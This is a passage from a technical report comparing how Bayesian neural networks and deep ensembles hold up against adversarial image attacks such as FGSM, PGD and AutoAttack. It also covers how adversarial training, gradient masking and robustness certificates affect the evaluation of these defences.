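Detection looks workable under FGSM because the attack often leaves an image close to the boundary between classes, where predictive entropy is high. Suppose a two-class model gives the true class of a clean image a probability of 0.99, for an entropy of 0.056. If a single step lowers that probability to 0.40, the model misclassifies the image, but the entropy rises to 0.673 and a detector can easily flag it. If further steps lower the probability to 0.001, the entropy falls to 0.008, which is below its value for the clean image.

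PGD can reach a confident wrong prediction without an uncertainty term in its objective. Its loss rises as long as the true class loses probability, and the other classes gain what it loses. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so once one of those classes is ahead, later steps tend to raise its probability further. FGSM computes its only gradient at the clean image, before it is clear which class will overtake the true one, and can't adjust its direction afterwards. With several classes, the single step may spread the lost probability over a number of them.

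This also explains why Feinman and colleagues got different results when they stopped the attack at the first error than when they continued past it. Feng and colleagues saw the same pattern in their histograms, where uncertainty was no lower on FGSM images than on clean ones. High uncertainty under FGSM therefore partly indicates an unfinished attack. Carlini and Wagner had already warned in 2017 against testing detectors with FGSM alone, since most detectors that catch FGSM fail against stronger attacks.

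### Attacking the uncertainty itself

An attacker may want to change a model's uncertainty without caring about its accuracy. The attacker might lower the uncertainty so that the model accepts an image that belongs to none of the known classes and should be rejected. Or the attacker might raise it so that the model rejects good images and people have to check them all.

Arce and colleagues cover both aims with their attack on the whole predictive distribution. The attacker picks a target probability tₖ for each class and looks for the changed image x′ that minimises

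−Σₖ tₖ log p̄ₖ(x′)

If the target gives one class a probability of 1, this is an ordinary targeted attack, which makes the model confident in that class when it succeeds. If the target gives every class the same probability, the sum is smallest when the averaged prediction is uniform, so the attack raises entropy as far as it can. A second version instead minimises the squared distance between the averaged prediction and the target.

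They tested these attacks on a small variational network trained on MNIST, using images of the letters A to J from the notMNIST dataset as unfamiliar inputs. Without an attack, entropy was low on digits and higher on letters. The attacks raised entropy on digits and lowered it on letters. Raising entropy was easier, but changes with a total length of 0.5 were enough to make the two groups almost indistinguishable, and accuracy after rejection dropped sharply at every rejection rate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 0.5 is a very small change, equal to 0.018 per pixel when spread evenly over 784 pixels. FGSM at a radius of 0.3 can produce a change of length 8.4.

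In a similar test, Feng and colleagues attacked only the unfamiliar images, to make the model more certain about them. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar images were house numbers from SVHN. The dropout network had an average selective accuracy of 77.51% with no attack, 75.31% under FGSM and 15.31% under PGD. The variational and function-space networks scored 15.33% and 15.24% under PGD.

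All three PGD scores are almost exactly at the derived minimum of 15.3%, so PGD left the detectors with no detection ability, whereas a single gradient step had barely affected them. The derivation fits this test well because a network trained only on the CIFAR-10 classes misclassifies every house number. Comparing the scores with the stated minimum of 12.5% would wrongly suggest that the detectors kept a little of their ability.

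### Deep ensembles under the same kind of attack

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, attacked a deep ensemble and three other models with unfamiliar images. Their attack finds the class the model ranks first and moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the loss for that class. This is FGSM with its sign reversed and the model's prediction used as the label. Repeating the step makes the model increasingly confident.

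Two of the other models, DUE and SNGP, put a Gaussian process on top of the features of a single network. The third, DUQ, compares an image's features with a stored centre for each class. Every model rejected an image if its highest class probability was below 0.9. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images rejected by models trained on MNIST (tested on letters) and on CIFAR-10 (tested on house numbers), with attack radii of 0.1 and 0.016:

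| Model | Letters, no attack | Letters, attacked | House numbers, no attack | House numbers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 44% | 26% | 53% | 43% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% |
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% |

The deep ensemble's rejection rate fell by the fewest percentage points on both datasets, but that doesn't make it the most robust, because its rate was the lowest to begin with and it may have faced a weaker attack. Zeng and colleagues write that they used a single step against ensembles, although their table captions give ten iterations for every model.

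The results at larger radii suggest that the ensemble did face a single step. On house numbers it rejected 39% of the attacked images at a radius of 0.016 (a second table gives this figure instead of 43%), 59% at 0.031 and 76% at 0.063. An attacker allowed larger changes can still make the smaller one, so a good attack can't get worse as the radius grows, but a single-step attack can because it may overshoot. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the best radius differs between datasets, but a properly run attack at 0.063 would leave the ensemble rejecting at most 39% of the images.

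None of these results show whether Bayesian networks do better than ensembles. DUE and SNGP are related to Bayesian networks but don't have a distribution over all their weights, so even a fair version of this test wouldn't answer that question. Feng and colleagues tested four Bayesian methods and no ensemble. Arce and colleagues include a deep ensemble in their supplement, where they treat its members as posterior samples and attack their entropy with almost the same algorithm. This shows that an attacker can target an ensemble's uncertainty in the same way, but they plot the ensemble's result without a matched Bayesian network for comparison.

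Gal and Smith come closest to a direct comparison. On MNIST, an ensemble of ordinary networks had more regions of misplaced confidence than an ensemble of dropout networks. This gives some support to combining the two approaches, but it doesn't show whether a single Bayesian network beats an ordinary ensemble. The comparison also covered a two-dimensional map of generated images, many of them meaningless, rather than small changes to real digits.

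## Comparisons after training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Unlike averaging, it clearly raises accuracy under PGD, and it works on a single network. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

minimise over the weights w: the mean over training images of max L(x + η, y; w), with every pixel of η within ε

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD from a random starting point. For CIFAR-10 they use seven PGD steps, so each weight update needs seven extra gradient computations.

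Their single, ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The Bayesian networks that Feng and colleagues trained on clean images had about 5% accuracy under PGD at the same radius. Training on attacked images lowered the ordinary network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Very small networks did even worse, and some learned only to give every image the same class.

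A Bayesian network or an ensemble trained on attacked images should resist attacks fairly well even if averaging contributes nothing. To separate the effect of averaging from that of the training, an experiment needs two versions each of a single network and an averaging model, one trained on clean images and the other on attacked images.

### The FGSM step in the deep ensemble recipe

The original deep ensemble recipe includes an optional, mild form of adversarial training. Each member trains on every image together with an FGSM version computed against that member, minimising the sum of the losses on the two. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend a radius of 1% of the input range, about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255 and well below the standard test radii.

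Training on attacked images was meant to improve uncertainty estimates. Using both the original and attacked versions raises the probability of the correct class in a small neighbourhood of each image, which smooths the prediction. FGSM changes the image in a direction that increases the loss, so it should smooth more effectively than random noise, and on MNIST it did. Training with FGSM images also improved accuracy and the quality of the probabilities on MNIST for ensembles of every size. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. These results are for clean images and do not measure accuracy under attack.

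If an ensemble trained on FGSM images beats a Bayesian network trained on clean images, the advantage could come from the averaging or from the FGSM images. The result is even harder to interpret when the test also uses FGSM, because the ensemble was trained on that attack. Sensoy and colleagues left their FGSM-trained ensemble out of the attack test for this reason.

The radius used in training also matters. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM is a reasonable attack to train against at small radii, where the loss is often close to linear and FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD. At large radii, the network overfitted to the FGSM images and had no resistance to PGD. The recommended radius of 1% is probably small enough to avoid this overfitting, but Louizos and Welling trained their MNIST ensemble at 0.25, which is probably large enough to cause it.

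### Learning to spoil the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* how a network can resist FGSM without becoming robust. Training against a one-step attack rewards a low loss on the images the attack produces. A network can achieve this by classifying every nearby image correctly, or by curving its loss surface near the training image so that the gradient gives the attack the wrong direction.

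An example with a single input illustrates the second solution. Suppose the score is 1.0 at the training image, a positive score is correct, and the score rises with slope 10. FGSM lowers the input by 0.2, which reduces the score to −1.0 and causes an error. Now suppose training reverses the slope within 0.01 of the image and leaves it at 10 everywhere else. At the image, the score now falls as the input rises, so FGSM raises the input by 0.2. This increases the score to 2.8, making the attacked image easier to classify than the original. Lowering the input by 0.2 would still cause an error, with a score of −0.8, but FGSM no longer moves the input in that direction.

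A small random step before the gradient step gets the attacker away from the bend. In the example, a random step of 0.1 downwards followed by a gradient step of 0.1 reaches −0.8. A random step upwards fails because the gradient step undoes it. A real image has many pixels, so the random step would move about half of them in the right direction.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, a large network for ImageNet photographs. They used a close relative of FGSM that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely, with a radius of 16/256. Here are their results, converted from error rates to accuracy:

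| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| one step | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| random step, then one step | 20.0% | 35.2% |
| two steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |
| one step, computed on another network | 56.2% | 63.7% |

Adding a random step to the attack halved the accuracy of the network trained on one-step attacks, although the training seemed to have almost solved the problem when the attack lacked that step. Images computed on a different network, Inception v4, also lowered accuracy more than images computed on the trained network itself, which is one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. The trained network's gradient had not vanished. It was larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), but it pointed in a direction less useful to the attack.

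Adding the random step to training didn't solve the problem either. A network trained this way on MNIST correctly classified over 90% of images attacked the same way, but only 18.0% of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD.

Tramèr and colleagues propose a remedy called ensemble adversarial training, which has little to do with deep ensembles despite its name. They train a single network, and some of the attacked images it trains on come from several other networks that were trained beforehand and kept fixed. The network in training can't influence those images, so it can't make them harmless by changing the shape of its own loss. At test time it predicts alone.

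With three such helper networks, Inception v3's accuracy under the most damaging attack transferred from other networks rose from 59.2% to 66.6%. Its accuracy under the one-step white-box attack fell from 73.4% to 56.7%, partly because it had trained on fewer attacks computed on itself. It remained about as vulnerable to stronger white-box attacks as before. One-step white-box accuracy would therefore rank the two training methods in the wrong order for an attacker who can only compute attacks on other networks.

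A deep ensemble trained with the optional FGSM step lacks this protection because each member trains on images computed against itself and could learn its own bend. Averaging could even help hide the problem if the bends in different members push the combined gradient in different wrong directions.

### Adv-BNN and its lost lead

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined adversarial training with variational inference. They kept the usual bell curve for each weight but replaced each training image with the attacked version that is worst for the network's members on average:

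maximise Σᵢ min E_q[ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ′, w) ] − KL[ q(w) ‖ p(w) ]

The minimum runs over all images xᵢ′ within the radius of xᵢ. They approximated it with PGD, drawing new weights at each step.

The Adv-BNN experiments on CIFAR-10 used VGG, a convolutional architecture, and a radius of 0.035, slightly above the standard one. Adv-BNN had 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 31.1% for an ordinary network with adversarial training, which is the 14-point gain in the paper's abstract. Their clean accuracies were almost the same, at 79.7% and 80.3%, so a difference on clean images can't explain the gap.

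Liu and colleagues also tested a Bayesian network trained on clean images and concluded that it had no defensive value by itself. Attack images computed against it fooled an ordinary network about 85% as effectively as images computed against the ordinary network itself, and attacks transferred similarly from the ordinary network to the Bayesian one. So any benefit from averaging in these experiments appeared only after adversarial training.

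Zimmermann rechecked the result with gradients averaged over several members, as described earlier. The check covers only STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs, because problems in the published code prevented tests on the other datasets. Zimmermann also retuned the adversarial training of the ordinary network. Combining the two papers' figures shows how much each change mattered:

| Network on STL-10, all with adversarial training | Clean | PGD at 0.035 | PGD at 0.07 |
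|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original settings | 63.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN, one member's gradient per step | 59.9% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged gradients | 59.9% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, also trained with averaged gradients | 53.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

At a perturbation size of 0.035, Adv-BNN originally led by 10.2 points. The better attack reduced that lead by 7.3 points and the better baseline by another 3.2, leaving Adv-BNN 0.3 points behind, which is a tie with 8,000 test images. At 0.07, Adv-BNN went from 14.1 points ahead to 2.2 behind, mostly because of the better attack.

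Adv-BNN still had an advantage over the retuned ordinary network, because it matched that network's robustness at 0.035 and was 6 points more accurate on clean images. Retuning had made the ordinary network more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 9 points. However, 30.3% is still only an upper limit, because Zimmermann's attack follows the mean of the members' loss gradients, not the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. The version trained with averaged gradients did slightly better than the ordinary network, but Zimmermann says the choice of settings may explain the difference.

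Liu and colleagues checked their attack by running it for up to 1,000 steps, and accuracy barely changed after the first 20. This is weak evidence that the attack had converged, because running more steps doesn't remove the noise from the gradient. Suppose one member's gradient has the correct sign for a pixel 58% of the time, and each step moves the pixel by a fifth of the radius. The pixel wanders back and forth, and its average position settles at 54% of the radius, however long the attack runs. If averaging ten gradients raises the share of correct signs to 74%, the pixel settles at about 89%.

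The 14-point gain on CIFAR-10 has not been checked in the same way. If averaged gradients lowered Adv-BNN's accuracy by 7 points there too, half of the gain would remain, and retuning the ordinary network could reduce it further. Judging by the STL-10 results, most of Adv-BNN's real robustness comes from training on attacked images.

### Two DenseNets that cross

Uchendu, Campoy and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, trained ordinary and variational versions of DenseNet121, a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. They trained each version both with and without attacked images, which gave them the four models needed to separate the effect of adversarial training from the effect of averaging. The adversarial training used ten PGD steps at a radius of 0.03.

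The tests used FGSM and PGD at radii up to 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and on 10,000 aircraft photographs, each labelled with one of 30 manufacturers. On CIFAR-10, the variational Bayesian network trained on clean images did better under attack than the ordinary one. Of the two adversarially trained networks, the ordinary one did better at radii below 0.03 and the Bayesian one did better above 0.03.

The crossing point is at the radius used in training, which is almost exactly the standard radius for CIFAR-10. Averaging therefore added nothing at the radius that most papers report, and the Bayesian network led only for changes larger than those it trained on. Uchendu and colleagues see its slow, steady decline at large radii as a strength, but a slow decline can also mean that the attack is failing to find changes that would fool the network.

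On the aircraft photographs, the adversarially trained Bayesian network beat its ordinary counterpart by a wide margin. It also had the highest clean accuracy of all the models, 58.6%, so it may have started with an advantage unrelated to attacks.

Uchendu and colleagues tried to rule out a weak attack as the explanation by averaging gradients over 30 samples, and the Bayesian networks remained robust. However, they describe the averaging as being over transformations of the image, such as slight tilts. This keeps an attacked image effective when it is tilted, but it reduces the noise from random weights only if the attack also draws new weights for each sample. An independent repeat is unlikely because the computation took about 10 days for CIFAR-10 and 53 days for the aircraft images.

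Adversarial training also worsened the variational network's calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When trained on clean images, the network was almost perfectly calibrated. After adversarial training it was somewhat overconfident, and at times worse calibrated than the ordinary network with the same training. A user who wants a Bayesian network for its uncertainty estimates may therefore lose part of that benefit by training it to resist attacks.

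### Networks that push each other apart

The similarity of Adv-BNN's members may help explain its weak results. They all lie near one solution, so one perturbation may fool most of them. Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, warn that this kind of adversarial training can lead to mode collapse, where the approximation covers one peak of the posterior and misses the rest.

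Their alternative trains n networks in parallel with Stein variational gradient descent. The update for network i is

wᵢ ← wᵢ − (step size) × Σⱼ [ k(wⱼ, wᵢ) ∇L(wⱼ) − (γ/n) ∇k(wⱼ, wᵢ) ]

Here L is the loss on attacked images, and k measures how similar two networks' weights are, from 1 for identical weights down to 0. The first term lowers the loss, with similar networks sharing their gradients. The second term pushes the networks apart, with a strength set by γ. The mutual information between label and weights measures how much the networks disagree, and a further penalty pushes it to be the same on an attacked image as on the clean original.

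Doan and colleagues report gains of up to 20% over both ordinary adversarial training and Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, under PGD with a perturbation size of 0.035. They averaged gradients in both training and the attack, so Zimmermann's first objection doesn't apply. But they too averaged the gradients of the members' losses, a mistake that could matter most in a method designed to make members different.

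The result is also as much evidence about ensembles as about Bayesian networks. If the networks are so far apart that k is zero between any two of them, the update trains each network separately on attacked images, and the model is a deep ensemble trained on PGD images. The gain can be credited to the Bayesian part only if the method beats such an ensemble with the same number of members, which is harder to beat than a single network or a one-peak variational network.

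### Uncertainty about the attacker

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, by Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, treats the attack as uncertain. For each training image x, it uses a distribution over attacked images x′, called an adversarial channel, instead of one worst image. The simplest channel only adds Gaussian noise to the image. Others apply a known attack, such as a single gradient step, and add noise to the result. Ordinary adversarial training is the limit in which the channel always returns the worst image and the posterior shrinks to one set of weights.

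The image experiments use MNIST and a small convolutional network with variational inference. The attacks limit the total length of the change (the L2 norm) to 2, not the change to each pixel. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, that is 0.07 per pixel. The one-step attack moves along the gradient itself and not its signs, so it isn't FGSM. Accuracy at a length of 2 was as follows, averaged over three test sets:

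| Training images | Clean | One step | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean only | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| half clean, half one-step attacks | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| the same, with random noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| mixture of noise and three kinds of one-step attack | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| half clean, half from a learned attacker | 96% | 81% | 60% |

Every row is for a variational Bayesian network, so the range from 6% to 70% comes entirely from differences in training. Without an ordinary network for comparison, the experiment can't show whether averaging contributed anything.

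Adding noise to a one-step attack raised accuracy under PGD surprisingly far, from 14% to 67% (second and third rows), and recovered the lost clean accuracy. The framework's explanation is that the network learns more from a random attacker than from a fixed one. A simpler possible explanation is that the noise reduces the bend in the loss. According to the paper's appendix, the noisy version also adds noise to the images it doesn't attack, which penalises any sharp bend close to a training image. Training an ordinary network with the same noise would show whether the Bayesian framework is needed.

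The table omits the paper's results for the two-stage attack from Feng and colleagues, and those results could mislead readers. The network trained on clean images scores 53% under this attack and 6% under PGD, so the supposedly stronger attack is a much weaker test of accuracy. The second stage apparently raises entropy here instead of lowering it, which moves confident errors back towards the boundary between classes, and many become correct again.

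The framework also includes a defence that does not change training. It compares the incoming image with stored training images, estimates which ones an attacker could have altered to produce it, and averages the network's predictions for those. Its 81% accuracy under PGD was the highest in the experiment, and its accuracy on clean images was 89%. It took about 2.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for a normal prediction. The network never processes the attacked image directly, so the 81% is weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker's gradient accounted for the comparison step.

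### Whether the result is still a posterior

Feng et al. object that adversarially trained Bayesian networks are no longer Bayesian in the usual sense. If attacked images replace the data in the variational inference objective, the best solution is no longer the closest approximation to the posterior. Liu et al. and Uchendu et al. depart further from the posterior by shrinking the KL term, which weakens the prior's influence.

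Ye and Zhu's *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018), an early attempt to avoid the problem, alternates between drawing weights given an attacked dataset and drawing an attacked dataset given the weights. This is a standard way to sample from a joint distribution, provided that one exists. The 2025 framework includes a proof that none exists here. The rule for the weights makes pairs of weights and data with low loss more probable, while the rule for the attacker makes pairs with high loss more probable, so no single distribution can satisfy both. The method may still produce robust networks, but its samples don't come from a posterior.

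The framework's own reply is to change the model instead of the inference. It assumes that the label depends on an unseen attacked version of the image, which gives each training example the likelihood

p(y | x, w) = average of p(y | x′, w) over the channel's attacked images x′

Bayes' rule then gives a "robust posterior", which variational inference can approximate as usual. This answers the objection as long as the channel doesn't use the label. Most attacks use it, and the framework's learned attacker takes it as an input. Suppose the model gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the attack lowers the probability of whichever class is true by 0.2. The two likelihoods are then 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6 rather than 1, so they aren't a probability distribution over labels.

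*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) avoids this difficulty by not claiming to use a likelihood. It uses generalised Bayesian inference, which weights each set of parameters by its prior probability and by how small it makes a chosen loss. If that loss is the loss under attack, the result is an "adversarially robust posterior". The paper derives formal guarantees for this posterior in linear regression, but not in deep networks.

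The dispute matters for the theory of cancelling gradients, but not for someone who only wants a robust classifier, or for deep ensembles, which were never presented as following a posterior. The theorem requires training data that lie on a flat surface, so that the data leave the slopes off the surface undetermined. Attacked images lie off the surface and help to determine those slopes, so if an adversarially trained Bayesian network resists an attack, that is not evidence that gradients cancel.

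## What accuracy under a one-step attack can and cannot measure

Most comparisons so far use one number per model, its accuracy under FGSM. This is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, but it is often far too high to be useful.

### One corner of a very large cube

Take a predictor that never changes and an attack that replaces each test image x with some image x′ within the radius. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the predictor labels every image within the radius correctly. Since x′ is one of those images, the predictor must label it correctly too. Every image that counts towards robust accuracy therefore also counts towards accuracy under attack, so

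robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The proof doesn't depend on how the attack works. Even an attack that returns every image unchanged gives a valid bound, equal to the clean accuracy. However, the predictor must be fixed. If a Bayesian network draws new weights for each prediction, it can misclassify an image on one draw and not on the next. The simplest remedy is to draw one set of weight samples and use it for the whole test.

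The changes within the radius form a cube with one dimension per input value. FGSM tries a single corner, provided that no gradient component is zero and clipping doesn't alter the change. The cube has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶, for MNIST's 784 pixels, and about 10⁹²⁵ for the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image. FGSM picks the worst corner for a linear classifier, but for a deep network it may pick a harmless one, and the most harmful change may not be at a corner.

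### Two upper bounds don't make a ranking

Suppose model A has 80% accuracy under FGSM and model B has 35%. Both of these situations fit the scores:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 80% | 35% |
| Robust accuracy, if FGSM is close to the best attack on both | 75% | 30% |
| Robust accuracy, if A's gradient misleads FGSM | 5% | 30% |

To show that A is more robust, someone would have to prove that its robust accuracy is above 35%. That takes a lower bound, and no attack can provide one.

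FGSM scores can be badly misleading. Two of the small MNIST networks that Feng and colleagues trained scored 41.94% and 2.60% under FGSM, but 0.60% and 0.64% under PGD. The PGD scores show that both robust accuracies at this radius are between 0 and 0.64%, so the difference between them is too small to matter.

A low FGSM score is also informative. The network with 2.60% accuracy was wrong on more than 97% of the test set after an attack that used only one gradient per image, and no later experiment can show that this network is robust.

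Accuracy under FGSM also measures exactly how well a model withstands an attacker who can take only one gradient step, perhaps for lack of time. Even this attacker should try several step sizes up to the radius, reusing the same gradient, because the full step can overshoot.

### Other reasons a gap can mislead

Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the unchanged image is also within the radius. Unequal clean accuracy therefore makes scores under attack hard to compare. If one model falls from 98% to 49% and another from 90% to 47%, the first classifies more attacked images correctly but loses a larger share of the images it got right before the attack (50% against 48%).

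In the MNIST tests of *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, the network trained on a mixture of attacks had 86% accuracy after a one-step attack, and the defence that compares each image with stored training images had 83%. But the mixture-trained network lost 11 points from its clean accuracy, while the other defence lost only 6, and their accuracy ranking reversed under PGD.

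Sampling error is easier to deal with. An accuracy p measured on N images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), which at 20% accuracy is 1.3 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.4 for 10,000. If two models with about 20% accuracy are tested on different sets of 1,000 images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points.

Testing both models on the same images can do much better. If only A is right on b images and only B is right on c, A leads by (b − c)/N, with a standard error of

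√( b + c − (b − c)²/N ) / N

Suppose model A leads model B by 2 points on 1,000 images. If only A is right on b = 30 images and only B is right on c = 10, the standard error of the lead is 0.6 points and the lead is convincing. If b = 160 and c = 140, the standard error is 1.7 points and the lead could easily be chance. We can't tell which case applies from the two accuracy percentages alone.

Testing on more images doesn't reduce variation between training runs. Feng and colleagues report 16.86% accuracy under FGSM for a variational ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, with a spread of 5.64 points. Sampling error on the 10,000 test images would be about 0.4 points. If the spread is a standard deviation and a team trains three networks for each of two methods with this spread, the difference between the methods' average accuracies has a standard error of 4.6 points. Under PGD the spread was 0.10 points,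 because every run failed almost completely.

The choice of radius can also change the ranking. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models at ten different radii. With a limit on the total length of the change, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. With a limit on the change to each pixel, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Ranks exaggerate small differences, since two nearly tied models can swap places over a handful of images, but some of the accuracy curves did cross.

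MNIST is a poor guide to other data. Feng and colleagues say it is widely accepted that many defences that work on MNIST fail elsewhere. One reason is that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. If every pixel is exactly 0 or 1, a change of 0.3 can't push any of them past 0.5, so a classifier that first rounds each pixel undoes the attack completely. Rounding the pixels of a colour photograph would destroy most of its detail.

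Finally, the same attack may work better on one type of model than another. For example, sampling noise weakens an attack on a Bayesian network that keeps drawing new weights, but it doesn't weaken an attack on a deep ensemble, so the same code is a harder test for the ensemble.

How far this can go is clear from two CIFAR-10 defences tested by Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. APGD is an improved version of PGD, and FAB searches for the smallest harmful change:

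| | First defence | Second defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.52% | 93.79% |
| APGD with the usual loss | 89.48% | 2.06% |
| FAB | 0.00% | 58.13% |
| Worst case over four attacks | 0.00% | 0.26% |

APGD alone makes the first defence look far better, and FAB alone makes the second look far better. Neither has any robustness worth mentioning.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid such failures. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds.

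Two of the attacks are versions of APGD. It starts with steps of twice the radius and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best image so far. One version uses the usual loss. The other uses a loss based on the raw scores z, whose basic form is

−( z_y − largest score of any other class ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

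where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Scores of 20, 12 and 4, with the true class first, give −0.5, and so do scores of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. A network therefore can't spoil this attack just by having very large scores.

The third attack is FAB. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack. On MNIST it was the strongest of the four against almost every model, which is a reason to distrust MNIST results based only on gradient attacks.

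Different attacks fool different images, so counting the worst case for each image can give a lower accuracy than even the strongest single attack. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy under the four attacks was 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%, but the model classified only 18.50% of the images correctly under all four. Across 49 models without random parts, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them.

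AutoAttack needs adapting for Bayesian networks. For classifiers with random parts, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients of the loss at each step. On a model that averages probabilities, this gives the mean of the members' loss gradients instead of the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. A better way is to hold the members fixed and combine them into one function that returns log p̄ₖ for each class k. Applying a softmax to these values gives back p̄ₖ exactly, so standard software, which applies a softmax, computes the correct gradient. AutoAttack's score-based loss needs at least three classes, so it doesn't work on two-class data such as cats and dogs.

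Even a well-adapted AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound.

### The smallest change that fools the model

A minimum-norm attack has no fixed radius. It looks for the smallest change that makes the model wrong on each image. If d(x) is the size of the change it finds, with d(x) = 0 for an image the model already gets wrong, then

accuracy at radius ε = share of test images with d(x) > ε

One run therefore gives the whole accuracy curve. If five images have distances d(x) of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, accuracy is 80% at ε = 0, 40% at 0.03 and 20% at 0.1. The attack may miss the smallest harmful change, so d(x) can only err by being too large, and the curve is an upper bound on the true accuracy at every radius.

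Scionis and colleagues run several such attacks and keep the smallest distance for each image. They choose the attacks, and how long to run each, to match the result of running their whole pool as closely as possible. At the standard radii with a limit on the change to each pixel, their method was nearly as strong as AutoAttack, which was ahead by 0.2 points on average. The main benefit of their method is that it gives the whole curve of accuracy against radius.

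They also propose a shortcut. More computation can only lower a curve, so they reject a new model if its curve after a short test is already below an older model's curve after a full test. This saves time, but it doesn't prove that the older model is more robust, because the older model's curve is also an upper bound and a better attack might lower it below the new model's.

Bayesian networks raise two further difficulties. First, the pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it doesn't faithfully test models with masked gradients. Second, minimum-norm attacks stop very close to the decision boundary, where a new draw of weights can easily undo the error. For this reason, Croce and Hein consider FAB unsuitable for testing randomised models. Holding the members fixed solves only the second problem.

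The largest version also uses up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, or up to 1.2 million if each prediction averages 100 members.

### Certificates

A certificate proves that no change within the radius can alter the prediction. The share of images that a model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists is a lower bound on robust accuracy:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

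The two bounds can be very close. At a radius of 0.3, one ordinary MNIST network had a certified accuracy of 93.32%, and Croce and Hein measured 93.96% under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy is therefore known to within 0.64 points.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that finding the exact worst change is NP-hard. Exact methods can take exponential time, so many certificates use faster approximations.

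The simplest is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. For the four-input classifier from the start of this report, a radius of 0.05 lets the score move from 1.0 by at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 in either direction. The score stays between 0.5 and 1.5, which is always positive, so no change within that radius can flip the prediction.

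In deeper networks the ranges become too wide, because the method treats units as independent even when they share inputs. If two units both copy a pixel that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the method gives it a range of −0.2 to 0.2. An image without a certificate may therefore still be safe.

Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, extended the method to averaged predictions. For each member, they calculate the lowest probability the true class can have within the radius and the highest each rival can have. They average these bounds over the members. If the true class's average lower bound is above every rival's average upper bound, no change within the radius can make the model misclassify the input.

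Suppose there are two classes and two networks, and the lower bounds on the true class's probability are 0.9 and 0.3. Their average is 0.6, and the other class's average upper bound is 0.4, so the averaged prediction is safe even though the second network has no certificate of its own. The proof requires only a fixed list of networks, however they were obtained, so it applies equally to a deep ensemble.

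Wicker and colleagues tested Bayesian networks with one hidden layer on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. After standard training, certified accuracy was 0% for every inference method, including HMC, although HMC looked resistant to PGD. A different attack might therefore still succeed, as they concluded. Training on images perturbed by PGD raised accuracy under PGD to about 80%, but certified accuracy stayed at 0%. Only training that directly improved the interval bounds produced certificates, for up to 75% of the test images.

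The errors that Feng and colleagues found in the attack code for these experiments should not affect the certificates, which don't use the attack.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy reached about 50%, but at a radius of 1/255, an eighth of the standard one. Feng and colleagues note that certificates generally hold only for much smaller changes than the usual attacks make. The 93.32% on MNIST is an exception.

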